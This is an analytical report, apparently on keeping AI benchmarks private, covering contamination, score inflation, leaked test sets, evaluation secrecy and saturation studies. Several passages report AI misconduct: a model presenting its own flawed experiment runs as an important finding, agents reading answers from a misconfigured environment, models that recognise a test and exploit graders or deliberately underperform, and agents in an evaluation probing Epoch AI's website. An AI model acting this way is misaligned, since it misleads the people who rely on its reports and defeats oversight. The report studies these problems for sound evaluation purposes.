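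Truong and colleagues credit public benchmarks with encouraging rapid progress, citing GLUE, a set of language tests that models saturated within a year of its launch. But models can also master unreleased tests. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI said on its podcast that many early tasks in MirrorCode, a software benchmark he was developing, had become too easy before the benchmark came out. In MirrorCode, a model must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and from experiments with a working copy. Developers could not have trained on the unreleased tasks, although their models may have seen the original programs' code. Ho said on the same podcast that FrontierMath, which is mostly private, was approaching saturation after one or two years.

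None of this shows how much faster AI would develop if a forecasting organisation released its tasks. A good test would compare progress on two similar skills, only one of which had a public task suite, but nobody in the forum discussion offered such a comparison. A single suite probably has little effect on the largest companies. The argument is stronger for a large suite of difficult tasks with reliable graders, particularly if it tests a dangerous skill for which developers have little training material.

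### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Some tests need the organisation's own staff because they know what good work looks like. Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* proposed one such test: pick tasks people regularly do in their jobs, see how well AI does them, and repeat this as models improve. Ho tried it on his own work in February 2026. The AI failed every task, but he predicted this would change by the end of the decade.

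Epoch AI expanded the idea in October by giving six models 11 tasks from five areas of its work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

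Epoch AI marked the models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%. This is the share of requirements they met, not the share of tasks they completed, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

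The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models, it gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the tested models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

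In November, Epoch AI tested newer models on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results for those two models and four others. None of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model can evidently lead an index made up mostly of standard benchmarks and still fall short of what one employer expects. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the report came out on 17 November, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT Work, so Epoch AI probably had access to the model beforehand.

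The October summary gives each model's average score by area, describes several failures and shows Fable's chart beside the designer's. Readers can decide which chart is better, but they cannot recalculate the 65% from the summary. Even if they had all the tasks, outsiders would struggle to apply Epoch AI's standards as its staff do. Those standards are also a limited measure of AI in general. Another employer might accept work that Epoch AI would send back, and people judging whether AI can do their own jobs may be stricter than they realise.

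With only 11 tasks, going from complete failure to complete success on one raises the average by about nine points if all tasks count equally. Models also get only one attempt at each task, which adds to the uncertainty and may understate what they could do with a second try or a little help.

Hong and colleagues have already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing mastered tasks keeps the test focused on what AI cannot yet do, but it complicates comparisons over time. A model that averages 68% across 12 tasks, with 100% on one of them, would average 65% once that task was removed. To track progress between rounds, Epoch AI would have to keep counting mastered tasks or report separately on the tasks that appear in every round.

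## How much publication inflates scores

Much of the case for keeping a benchmark private depends on how far publication raises scores above models' actual ability. A forecasting organisation can publish its benchmark and tolerate an error of a point or two, but an error of ten points that grows every year would be much worse.

### How the answers reach a model

Developers train language models on text scraped from much of the web, so the questions and answer key of a benchmark on a public website can end up in the training data without anyone intending it. Popular tests also spread as researchers print sample questions in papers, people discuss the hard ones on forums, and others translate the whole set. A developer can search its training data for the original wording and delete what it finds, but this misses paraphrases and translations, which can teach a model the same answers.

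Some benchmarks use questions whose answers were already online. SWE-bench, a coding test from 2023, takes its items from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each item pairs a reported problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects with the change that fixed it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out that many AI developers train on such projects. Their training data would include the fixes even if they deleted every copy of SWE-bench. Keeping the list of items secret would therefore protect a test like this less than one made of newly written questions.

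Training toward the test can also raise a score, without any leaked items.

An agent may also find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which reports on a study by Epoch AI, warns that agents with web access may come across the original dataset or pages that repeat parts of it. It also describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment had apparently been set up wrongly and included each project's later history, where the model could read the fixes. Testers can repair an environment and rerun the model, but they cannot remove an item from its training. Testers can also block or penalise lookups. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, agents have no internet access during AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. On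 FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, an attempt scores zero if a scanner finds that the agent looked up the solution.

### From memorised answers to a wrong forecast

A short formula shows how much memorised answers can add. Let *p* be the model's true accuracy, the share of items it would get right without having seen any of them. Let *s* be the share of items that it saw in training, and *r* the chance that it recalls the answer to a seen item. On unseen items, the model scores *p*. On a seen item, it recalls the answer with probability *r*, and otherwise has to work it out, succeeding with probability *p*. Its observed accuracy is

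$$(1-s)\,p+s\,[\,r+(1-r)\,p\,]=p+s\,r\,(1-p)$$

The last term is the inflation. It includes 1 − *p* because recalling an answer helps only when the model would otherwise have got the item wrong.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 40%, it saw a quarter of the items in training, and it recalls nine out of ten of those. Its score will be 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.60 = 53.5%. If the best models gain 20 points a year on this test, the extra 13.5 points equal about eight months of progress, and a forecaster who trusted the score would think models had reached this level about eight months too early.

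The formula assumes that the recalled items are about as hard for the model as the others. In the example, where recalled items make up 22.5% of the test, the score would still be 40% if the model could have solved all of them without recall, and 62.5% if it could have solved none. Hard questions may attract more discussion online, which would push the score towards 62.5%.

The yearly change in the observed score is the yearly change in true accuracy plus the yearly change in inflation. Constant inflation therefore raises every score by the same amount and leaves the slope of the trend correct, but growing inflation makes the trend too steep.

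The table applies this to a test on which true accuracy rises by 20 points a year. The chance of recall is 0.9 wherever the formula is used. The last column extends each trend at its average rate.

| | At the start | After one year | After two years | Average gain per year | Further wait until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 20% | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 18 months |
| Inflation stays at 13.5 points | 33.5% | 53.5% | 73.5% | 20 points | 10 months |
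| Models have always seen a quarter of the items | 38% | 53.5% | 69% | 15.5 points | 16 months |
| The share seen grows from none to a quarter to half | 20% | 53.5% | 78% | 29 points | 5 months |

Constant inflation makes the forecast eight months too early, and growing inflation makes it 13 months too early. In the third row, the share of seen items stays fixed, so inflation shrinks as models improve because they have fewer wrong answers left for memory to correct. The scores are too high but rise too slowly, and for this forecast the two errors nearly cancel.

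All three inflated series show 53.5% after one year, so a forecaster could not correct the trend using that year's inflation alone, even if it were measured perfectly. The forecaster would need to measure inflation in several generations of models.

A public test could plausibly follow the last row for some time, because copies accumulate online and each new model learns from more recent data. But inflation has to fall towards zero as true accuracy approaches 100%.

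### Giving models a matching test

Researchers can measure inflation by writing new items that match a public test and giving models both sets. If the sets are equally hard, the difference in scores is the inflation.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), by Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, compares models' scores on GSM8K, a published test of school mathematics, with their scores on about 1,200 new problems called GSM1k. People wrote the new problems without help from language models, and the researchers matched them to the originals on features such as the number of solution steps. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. Models that were better at predicting the text of GSM8K questions tended to have larger gaps, as we would expect if memory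 were partly responsible, although the relationship was loose.

GSM1k is mostly of historical interest now that models have mastered school arithmetic. Its reassuring result for the leading models is also weaker than it looks, because a small gap on an easy test may mean either that the model had seen few of the items or that it could solve nearly all of them anyway. If a model can solve 95% of a test without recall and has memorised the answers to 22.5% of it, the formula gives an inflation of only 1.1 points.

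Memorised answers can raise scores more on a harder test. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), by Aryan Gulati and colleagues, used programs to change the variables and constants in 100 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.9% on the originals and 19.6 percentage points less on the altered versions. If memory caused the whole drop, the formula implies that the model recalled the answers to about a quarter of the test. Memory probably caused only part of it, because changing the numbers can also make a problem harder to calculate. The estimate is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 problems. Still, the result suggests that inflation on a difficult public test can be much larger than the GSM1k study found for leading models.

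Matching tests measure memory of particular items but are poor at detecting training toward the test. If a developer bought thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K, its model would improve on GSM1k as well, and the gap between the two scores might not change. To detect that kind of training, a forecaster would need to test the same ability in a different form.

An organisation can easily create a matching test by publishing a random part of its own benchmark and comparing scores on the two parts, but this requires many items. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the 6,000 questions in the first version of AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and later removed them from the test. If a model answered about half of the questions correctly, the standard error of the difference between its scores on the 600 published and 5,400 unpublished questions would be about 2.2 points, so only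 a gap of more than about four points would clearly stand out from chance. With a 50-item benchmark, this method could detect only very large inflation.

### Two audits of coding tests

OpenAI has examined two widely used coding tests more closely than most public benchmarks have been. The first was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI created in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500. A model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, then writes a change that has to pass tests the model cannot see.

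In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were responsible for the slowdown. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In 18.8%, they checked for features that were not in the description. Another 5.1% had various other faults.

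If no model could solve those 82 problems without prior knowledge, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best model was less than three points below that. A forecaster looking only at the scores might have concluded that progress in AI coding was slowing, when the test had few unsolved problems left that models could fairly solve.

Flaws like these also make memory more valuable, because a model trained on the original fix may reproduce details that the hidden tests require but the problem description leaves out. In one problem from Django, a popular framework for building websites, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly request. A programmer who didn't know about the parameter could have written a working solution and still failed. GPT-5.2 mentioned it in its reasoning and correctly dated it to around Django 4.1.

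GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If memory explained all 31, it would have added 6.2 percentage points to a score out of 500 problems. The true figure could be lower, because the model may have guessed some of the missing requirements, or higher, because memory may have helped with ordinary problems too.

OpenAI then tested what GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorised. It gave GPT-5 the description, original fix and tests for each problem, and had it prompt each model for up to 15 turns. Another model rated how much the answers revealed. OpenAI also checked for cases in which GPT-5's prompts had given away too much, and its staff reviewed the strongest examples that it published.

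All three models reproduced details they could hardly have guessed. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for one problem after seeing a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a problem's description and fix when given only the problem's ID. That ID contains the project's name and the number of the original change on GitHub, so the model could have learned these details from the project itself rather than from a copy of the benchmark.

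This is strong evidence that the models had been trained on some of the answers, but it does not show how much their scores rose, because an ordinary test does not give a model 15 turns of help to reproduce an answer. OpenAI also published examples but not the share of problems each model could reproduce, so we cannot estimate *s* or *r*. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure during training. That may be right, but comparing benchmark scores with scores on newly fixed bugs from the same projects would test it better.

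OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there using the same questioning method, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter selected 286 tasks for review. AI agents investigated them under human supervision, and a researcher made the final judgements, counting 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the test). A separate group of engineers, five per task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the test is broken.

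Some of these faults make a task easier to pass because its tests are too weak to catch an incomplete solution. This was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the first review and 9.4% according to the engineers. The other faults, such as overly strict tests and misleading instructions, affected 23.3% and 24.7% of tasks respectively. A model that failed every task with one of these other faults could score at most about 77%.

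The best score was above that, so the model must have passed some tasks that look unfair. It may have worked out the missing requirements from the surrounding code, made lucky guesses or remembered the original fixes. OpenAI's second audit checked the tasks for flaws but did not test the models' memory, so all three explanations remain possible.

The flaws alone also cannot explain why scores rose by 57 points, because early and late models faced the same tasks. Greater ability, memorisation, better scaffolds and exploiting weak tests could all have contributed. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved one model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points. That is slightly more than the inflation in the example above, so differences in how models are tested could easily hide inflation of that size or be mistaken for it.

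### Artificial Analysis moves towards private tests

Artificial Analysis' ranking, the Intelligence Index, is a weighted average of several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis raised the index's private share from 20% to 40% on 4 September 2026 to "prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and to 45% later that month. Version 5, released in late October, raised it to 60%, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. These private shares include CritPt, a set of physics problems, although Artificial Analysis initially listed only its solutions as held out.

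The change limits how much inflation can reach the index. If each public test were inflated by 13.5 points and the private tests were not inflated, an index with 80% public weight would be 10.8 points too high. With 40% public weight, it would be 5.4 points too high. The 13.5 points is an assumption, and we need other evidence to know the real level of inflation.

The rankings changed as the private share grew. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the 40% version, but the two tied at 53 points in the 45% version. Version 5 brought a larger change. IT之家 reports that the gap between the overall leader and the best open-weight model, one whose developer lets others download it, grew from three points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, counted as open-weight although its developer had not yet released the weights, had 46. IT之家 attributed the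 wider gap to the new version removing gains that came from optimising models for public questions.

The effect of making tests private is hard to establish because the tests themselves changed. In September, for example, Artificial Analysis also replaced one public coding test with a harder one, Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which it reports scores of 59.1% for Astra and 52.0% for Fable. The test has a weight of 10%, so that difference was worth 0.7 points on the index, which may have helped Astra draw level whether or not any test was private.

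Version 5 changed much more, with only 35% of its weight coming from tests the index already used in the same form. Three tests new to the index account for 40%, and revised versions of CritPt and AA-Omniscience account for the other 25%. Artificial Analysis removed 30 of CritPt's 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them in every attempt. Removing easy problems can widen the gaps between scores even without contamination. For example, if one model solved 55 of the original problems and another solved 50, both including the easy 30, their scores would be about seven percentage points apart on the full set and 12.5 points apart on the remaining 40.

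Some of the largest gaps in version 5 were on public tests. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions, Opus scored 68% and Kimi 37%. The test has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for about three points of the 12-point gap between their overall scores. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which is also public, Astra scored 63% and Kimi 34%. These results do not fit well with the idea that private questions exposed the weaknesses of open-weight models.

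The other results are mixed. Kimi had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test. This could be because it was trained toward public benchmarks or because it is good at that kind of work. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 62.2% in September on a private test of office automation, not far behind Astra's 68.5%.

New models also change the rankings. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on version 5. The September and October rankings have different models at the top and use largely different tests.

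Artificial Analysis now has a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. IT之家 reports that the index places major language models released since November 2022 on one scale, using a method based partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Canary strings

An organisation that publishes its items can try to keep them out of training data by putting a canary string in every benchmark file. This is a unique piece of text, typically containing a long random code. Developers can search their data for the string and remove any document that contains it before they train a model.

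An outsider can also use the string to detect that a developer did not do this, by giving the model the first part of the code and asking it to continue. If the missing part has 16 random characters, each a digit or a letter from A to F, the chance of guessing it is about one in 18 quintillion, so a model that completes it has almost certainly seen the string in training.

A model may be able to complete a benchmark's canary string without having been trained on the questions, because the string may have appeared on a web page about canary strings or in another benchmark. A model that cannot complete the string may still have been trained on the questions, because it may have learned an answer without memorising a random sequence of characters.

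The method works only if developers look for the string and copies of the test keep it. Someone who pastes a question into a forum, or translates or paraphrases the test, will probably leave the string out. If a developer divides long files into sections before filtering them, it may delete only the section with the string.

OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for canary strings and that benchmark authors also consider password-protecting their files. A password can stop a web crawler, but it does not stop a person from opening the file and posting its contents elsewhere. Neither measure would have kept the SWE-bench fixes out of training data, because the original projects were already public and had no canary string. A canary string also does not stop developers from training toward the test.

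## How long a private benchmark stays unseen

A forecasting organisation can keep its benchmark off the web, but it still has to enter the questions into the models it tests. The strongest models run only on servers that their developers or cloud partners control, so each test sends the questions to a company that benefits from a high score. Sometimes a developer already has the questions, as OpenAI did with much of FrontierMath.

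### What a test run reveals

Testing a model through an API reveals the questions to its developer, but the answer key can stay on the tester's computer. A developer that stored the questions would have to find the answers itself. It could pay specialists to solve them, or run a stronger model many times and keep the most common answer.

A tester who uses a second language model as the grader usually sends it the reference answer or marking scheme, so the grader's developer receives the answer as well as the question. Testing a model as an agent also reveals to its developer how a task works, because the scaffold sends the model the contents of the files the agent opens and the output of the commands it runs.

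A developer that promises not to train on customers' prompts may still store them, for instance to investigate abuse. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, report that some developers offer certain customers zero data retention, a promise to keep no copy of the prompts. They could not tell whether outside evaluators get the same terms, or whether anyone could verify that a developer keeps to them.

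A tester can't tell from a model's responses whether the developer keeps a log of prompts. It can check the wording of its contract and ask the developer to admit an auditor. It can also use an invented sentence as a kind of canary string, sending it to only one developer and later asking that developer's new models to complete it. If a model completed the sentence correctly, that would be strong evidence that the developer had stored the prompt and trained on it, but a failure to complete it would show little.

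The risk grows with the number of developers and the number of years. If each developer has a probability *q* of misusing the questions in any one year, and these risks are independent, the chance that at least one of *d* developers does so within *t* years is

$$1-(1-q)^{dt}$$

If *q*, the annual chance of a leak through each developer, is 2%, the chance of at least one leak across six developers over three years is 30%. If *q* is 0.5%, the chance is 9%. Outsiders cannot reliably estimate *q*. Bucknall and colleagues warn of the risk but do not report a case in which a developer trained on an evaluator's questions. Even a single leak could badly distort a forecast, because it would raise the scores of one company's later models but not the others'.

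The makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, responded to this risk by keeping two hidden sets. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the makers tested OpenAI's o3 only on the "semi-private" set, which the makers accept may leak through commercial APIs. They keep the fully private set safer by not sending it to models behind those APIs, so it provides no scores for the models that forecasters most want to follow.

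### Keeping the questions from the developer

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with sets. For the model's owner *M* and the evaluator *E*, let *P* be the information that each wants to keep private and *R* the information that each needs from the other. They have a mutual privacy problem when

$$P_M\cap R_E\neq\varnothing\quad\text{and}\quad P_E\cap R_M\neq\varnothing$$

Developers and testers may each need information that the other wants to keep secret. A tester may need details of how the developer trained the model. The developer may not need to read the test questions, but it wants to know that testers are staying within agreed limits and protecting its secrets. The obvious way to check is to monitor what testers send to the model, including the questions.

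Developers also have more bargaining power than evaluators, because they take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and can withdraw if an evaluator asks for too much. A forecasting organisation that waits for a model's public release can buy access, but only on the terms offered to other customers.

Running the model on the tester's own machines, with no internet connection, keeps the benchmark completely private. This requires the model's weights, which most leading developers refuse to share because they are expensive to produce and a thief could copy them. The method therefore works mainly for open-weight models, which still trail the leading models, so a forecaster who relied on it would not be tracking the most capable systems.

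An intermediary could hold both the model's weights and the questions, run the test and release only the score. This needs no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary to be unbiased and keep their secrets.

Another approach is to use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets someone show they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data they used. A developer could prove that a particular model had produced a set of answers while keeping its weights secret. But the two auditing schemes of this kind that Bucknall and colleagues discuss assume that the developer can see the whole audit, so they don't keep the test secret. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on proving that a developer had not logged a tester's questions.

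The most promising option may be a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The chip first proves which program it is running. The developer then supplies encrypted weights, the tester supplies encrypted questions, and the program decrypts both inside the enclave and releases only the score. Andrew Trask and colleagues demonstrated a version of this in 2024. According to Bucknall and colleagues, that version could only run benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the tester, though not its weights.

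The first limit would matter less to a forecasting organisation than to a safety auditor, because the organisation mainly wants to run benchmarks. Agents would be harder to test in an enclave, because an agent that searches the web or uses an outside service sends information out of it, and those requests could reveal the task.

The organisation also has to store the items securely, which generally means limiting who can open them and keeping them away from public websites. In three incidents in October 2026, AI agents taking part in another organisation's evaluation probed Epoch AI's website. Epoch AI says they accessed no private data.

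### Picking the luckiest version

Private scores can be too high even if nobody outside the organisation ever sees a question, because a developer that submits many versions of a model can release the luckiest, as in the example of Meta's 27 versions of Llama 4. The size of the error depends on the number of items. If every version has a true accuracy of 50% and takes the same 100 hidden items, the standard error of each score is

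$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}}=0.05$$

or five points. If the errors are independent, the best of 27 versions will on average score about 60%, two standard errors too high. On new questions it would average 50%.

The table shows the average size of this error for different numbers of versions and items, again with a true accuracy of 50%.

| Versions tested | 50 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
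|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 points | 6 points | 2 points |
| 27 | 14 points | 10 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 18 points | 13 points | 4 points |

These figures are close to a worst case because versions of one model share most of their training and tend to get the same questions right. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, the ten-point error falls to five points.

As with memorised answers, the error distorts the slope of a trend only if its size changes over time. If developers went from testing five versions to testing 100 on a 100-item test, the change would add almost seven points of apparent progress.

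The organisation could run the winning version again, but reusing the same questions would remove only part of the error. A second run corrects for luck that comes from a model giving different answers on different runs. But several of the 100 questions may happen to depend on facts the model has learned, and it would have the same advantage the second time. New questions would correct for both kinds of luck. The organisation could also withhold all scores until the developer has decided which version to release.

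Developers who get scores back during development can gradually fit a model to questions they have never read, by keeping each change that raises the score and discarding the others. Reporting scores only for released models slows this but does not prevent it, because a company can still use one model's results when it builds the next.

### Preparing for a test of a known kind

A developer may be able to train toward a hidden test using just a few logged questions or a published description. If it knows how the tester calculates the score, it can also train to raise that score directly.

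Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups. Suppose a tester judges a filter for dangerous messages only by its true positive rate, the share of dangerous messages it catches. If 100 of 1,000 messages are dangerous, a filter that flags all 1,000 gets a perfect score, even though 900 of its warnings are false.

Bucknall and colleagues also compare AI testing with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Some Volkswagen cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When the software detected no test, it made the emission controls less effective. Bucknall and colleagues think Volkswagen could not have detected the test so precisely without detailed knowledge of the procedure.

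An AI developer could give evaluators one version of a model and customers another without any detection software, because it controls the servers and usually knows when an outside evaluation is taking place. Bucknall and colleagues suggest labelling each version with a unique identifier, which need not reveal anything about how the model works. The label would help only if the tester could be sure it was accurate, and they suggest cryptography may eventually provide that assurance. Testing a released model through an ordinary account at least gives the developer less warning.

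### Sixty benchmarks compared

If secrecy prevented all these problems, private benchmarks might stay useful longer than public ones. Akhtar and colleagues tested this as one of several hypotheses in their study of saturation. They began with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and reasonably recent results. They then added others to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests, for a total of 60.

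Akhtar and colleagues recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and authorship, whether its items and answers were public, and the scores of its top five models. Their saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth scores with the standard error of that gap. Of the 29 benchmarks that reached the 0.7 threshold for high saturation, 14 had an index of at least 0.9, which they call very high.

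Public and private benchmarks were similarly saturated. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues conclude that private test sets have "no protective effect" once people know what the questions are like.

The evidence for this is thin because the sample has very few private benchmarks. One version of the paper counts 56 public and 4 private, while a copy on a co-author's website counts 52 and 8. Both versions report no meaningful difference, but the change in the count suggests it isn't always obvious which benchmarks are private. The study also uses only two categories, so it does not separate tests that hide just their answers from tests that hide everything.

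A simple calculation shows how little four benchmarks can tell us. Suppose secrecy worked perfectly and none of the four was highly saturated. If we picked four benchmarks at random from the 60, of which 31 were not highly saturated, the chance that all four would come from those 31 is

$$\frac{31\times30\times29\times28}{60\times59\times58\times57}\approx 0.065$$

This is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so even the best possible result for secrecy would have failed the test. With eight private benchmarks, a result in favour of secrecy could pass, but only if no more than one of them was highly saturated.

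Akhtar and colleagues compared index values, which carry more information than a count of saturated benchmarks, but four values are still very few. If the values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two groups' averages would have to differ by about 0.3 to stand out from chance. The average index was 0.51 for benchmarks less than two years old and 0.60 for those more than five years old, and an effect of secrecy three times as large as that difference could still be hard to detect.

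Akhtar and colleagues' sample also limits what their study can show about secrecy. Most of the benchmarks had to appear in at least five developers' reports, which favours tests that developers know well. A forecasting organisation's in-house test that no developer mentions would probably not have qualified, although secrecy may protect that kind of test best.

Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that used all these properties together to predict the index. Age and the number of items had the most consistent effects, while whether a benchmark was public had no reliable effect. On its own, age was only weakly linked to saturation. The share of highly saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant.

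The link with size comes partly from the formula. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 87%. The index would be 0.96 on a 100-item test but 0.64 on a 10,000-item test, because the standard error is smaller on the longer test. More items do make it easier to tell models apart, but the study would have found some relationship of this kind even if size had no effect on the models' scores.

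### Saturation without contamination

Even a much larger study of saturation would not show whether secrecy prevents contamination, because models can also saturate a test by becoming good at the task. They did this with many early MirrorCode tasks before the benchmark's release. Such a test no longer helps to compare the best models, but its scores are still an accurate measure of their progress.

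Top models can also have similar scores well below 100%. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions to limit contamination, had an index of 0.99 in the study, although its best models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that a new kind of model could separate the scores again. Their definition of saturation requires scores to be near a ceiling, but their index measures only how close the scores are to each other. The 29 benchmarks they class as highly saturated may therefore include some that models are far from mastering.

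Contamination can make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose the top five models on a 500-item test score between 60% and 62%, giving a saturation index of 0.98. If the leading model had memorised enough answers to score 75%, the index would fall to 0.31, and the benchmark would appear to separate models better. A forecaster would mistake the memorisation for a sudden advance.

Benchmarks with documented problems, such as contamination, wrong answers or unclear questions, were more likely to be saturated than the rest. They were also older, at an average of 51.5 months against 30.9. Contamination may have pushed scores closer together, or people may have had longer to find problems in the older benchmarks, but the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

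The study is still a useful warning to forecasters that keeping a benchmark private may keep its scores trustworthy without making the benchmark last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, which suggests that writing careful, difficult questions may extend a benchmark's life more than hiding easy ones.

### Hiding the description as well

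An organisation might try to keep even descriptions of its benchmark out of training data, because developers who know what a test is like may be able to prepare for it. Concealing the description would make it harder to produce imitation questions. It could also stop models from recognising the test. A model that recognises it might behave differently than in normal use, for example by exploiting a known weakness in the grader or deliberately doing badly. An agent with web access could look up the description during the test, even if it was absent from the training data.

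To isolate a benchmark in this way, the organisation would publish scores without explaining the task format or giving examples. It would put its internal documents behind passwords, add canary strings to them, and ask its staff, question writers and auditors not to write about the test online. It would also have to avoid giving its agents tasks with distinctive names or layouts, since a developer could recognise these in its own logs.

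Isolation would make the scores much harder to interpret, because it would give up the public design that Truong and colleagues recommend. If an organisation announced that models could do 62% of its "research tasks", readers would not know whether the models had summarised papers or designed experiments. Forecasters elsewhere could not judge whether the result supported their own predictions.

It would also cut the organisation off from people who could improve its tests. METR (then part of ARC) once audited one of Anthropic's models. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who said afterwards that they could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues respond that developers could provide much of this help without learning what the test contains, by giving evaluators more access and information. Evaluators might then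 waste time rediscovering things the developer already knew, but they would keep their independence.

A private benchmark would also be hard to keep unseen. A news article could describe the test, and its author would have no obligation to block web crawlers. Each API run would show the tasks to the model's developer. The organisation could publish a false description as a decoy, but anyone who discovered this would have good reason to doubt its scores too.

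Bucknall and colleagues suggest letting an accreditation body inspect and approve evaluators, and allowing more secrecy for national security tests than for less sensitive ones. Accreditation would give readers some assurance that a hidden test was sound, but they still would not know what it measured.

The value of hiding a benchmark's description depends on how much knowing it would change what developers do. Most already train their models heavily on mathematics and coding, so they would learn little from hearing that a benchmark covers those subjects. Hiding the description would matter more for a test of an unusual skill, such as repairing an obscure type of machine from a written manual, because a developer might never train for it without knowing about the test.

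## Whether in-house testing reaches a model's maximum

When a benchmark's items are private, the organisation's own staff have to get the best performance out of every new model, often in a week or two. How close they come to the model's maximum depends on their budget, their skill and how much access developers give them.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that solves 40 of 100 problems may have failed the others because it lacks the ability, or because it ran out of tokens, lost track of its earlier work or wrote a correct answer in the wrong format. A better setup could turn some of those failures into successes, so testers normally treat a score as a lower bound on what the model can do. The score is a reliable lower bound only once they have ruled out memorised answers, lucky guesses and weak graders, all of which can push it above the model's real ability.

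The required answer format can also hide a model's ability. FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark of 68 problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved when Epoch AI chose them in August 2026. A model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check each step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an example of how much work this can add. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős conjecture, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A model that found such an argument but could not write it in Lean would get no credit on FrontierMath Erdős.

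### What a tester can change

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. In a study of how benchmark runs vary, Epoch AI compared four popular testing programs and found that each worded the instructions for GPQA Diamond differently and that their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, with different prompts and temperatures, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Because the test has only 198 questions, a single run has a standard error of about three points. Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated a run without changing anything, so the prompt may have made no difference. Epoch AI also found that developers' own GPQA Diamond scores now match independent runs, so in-house testing seems to work well for simple question-and-answer tests.

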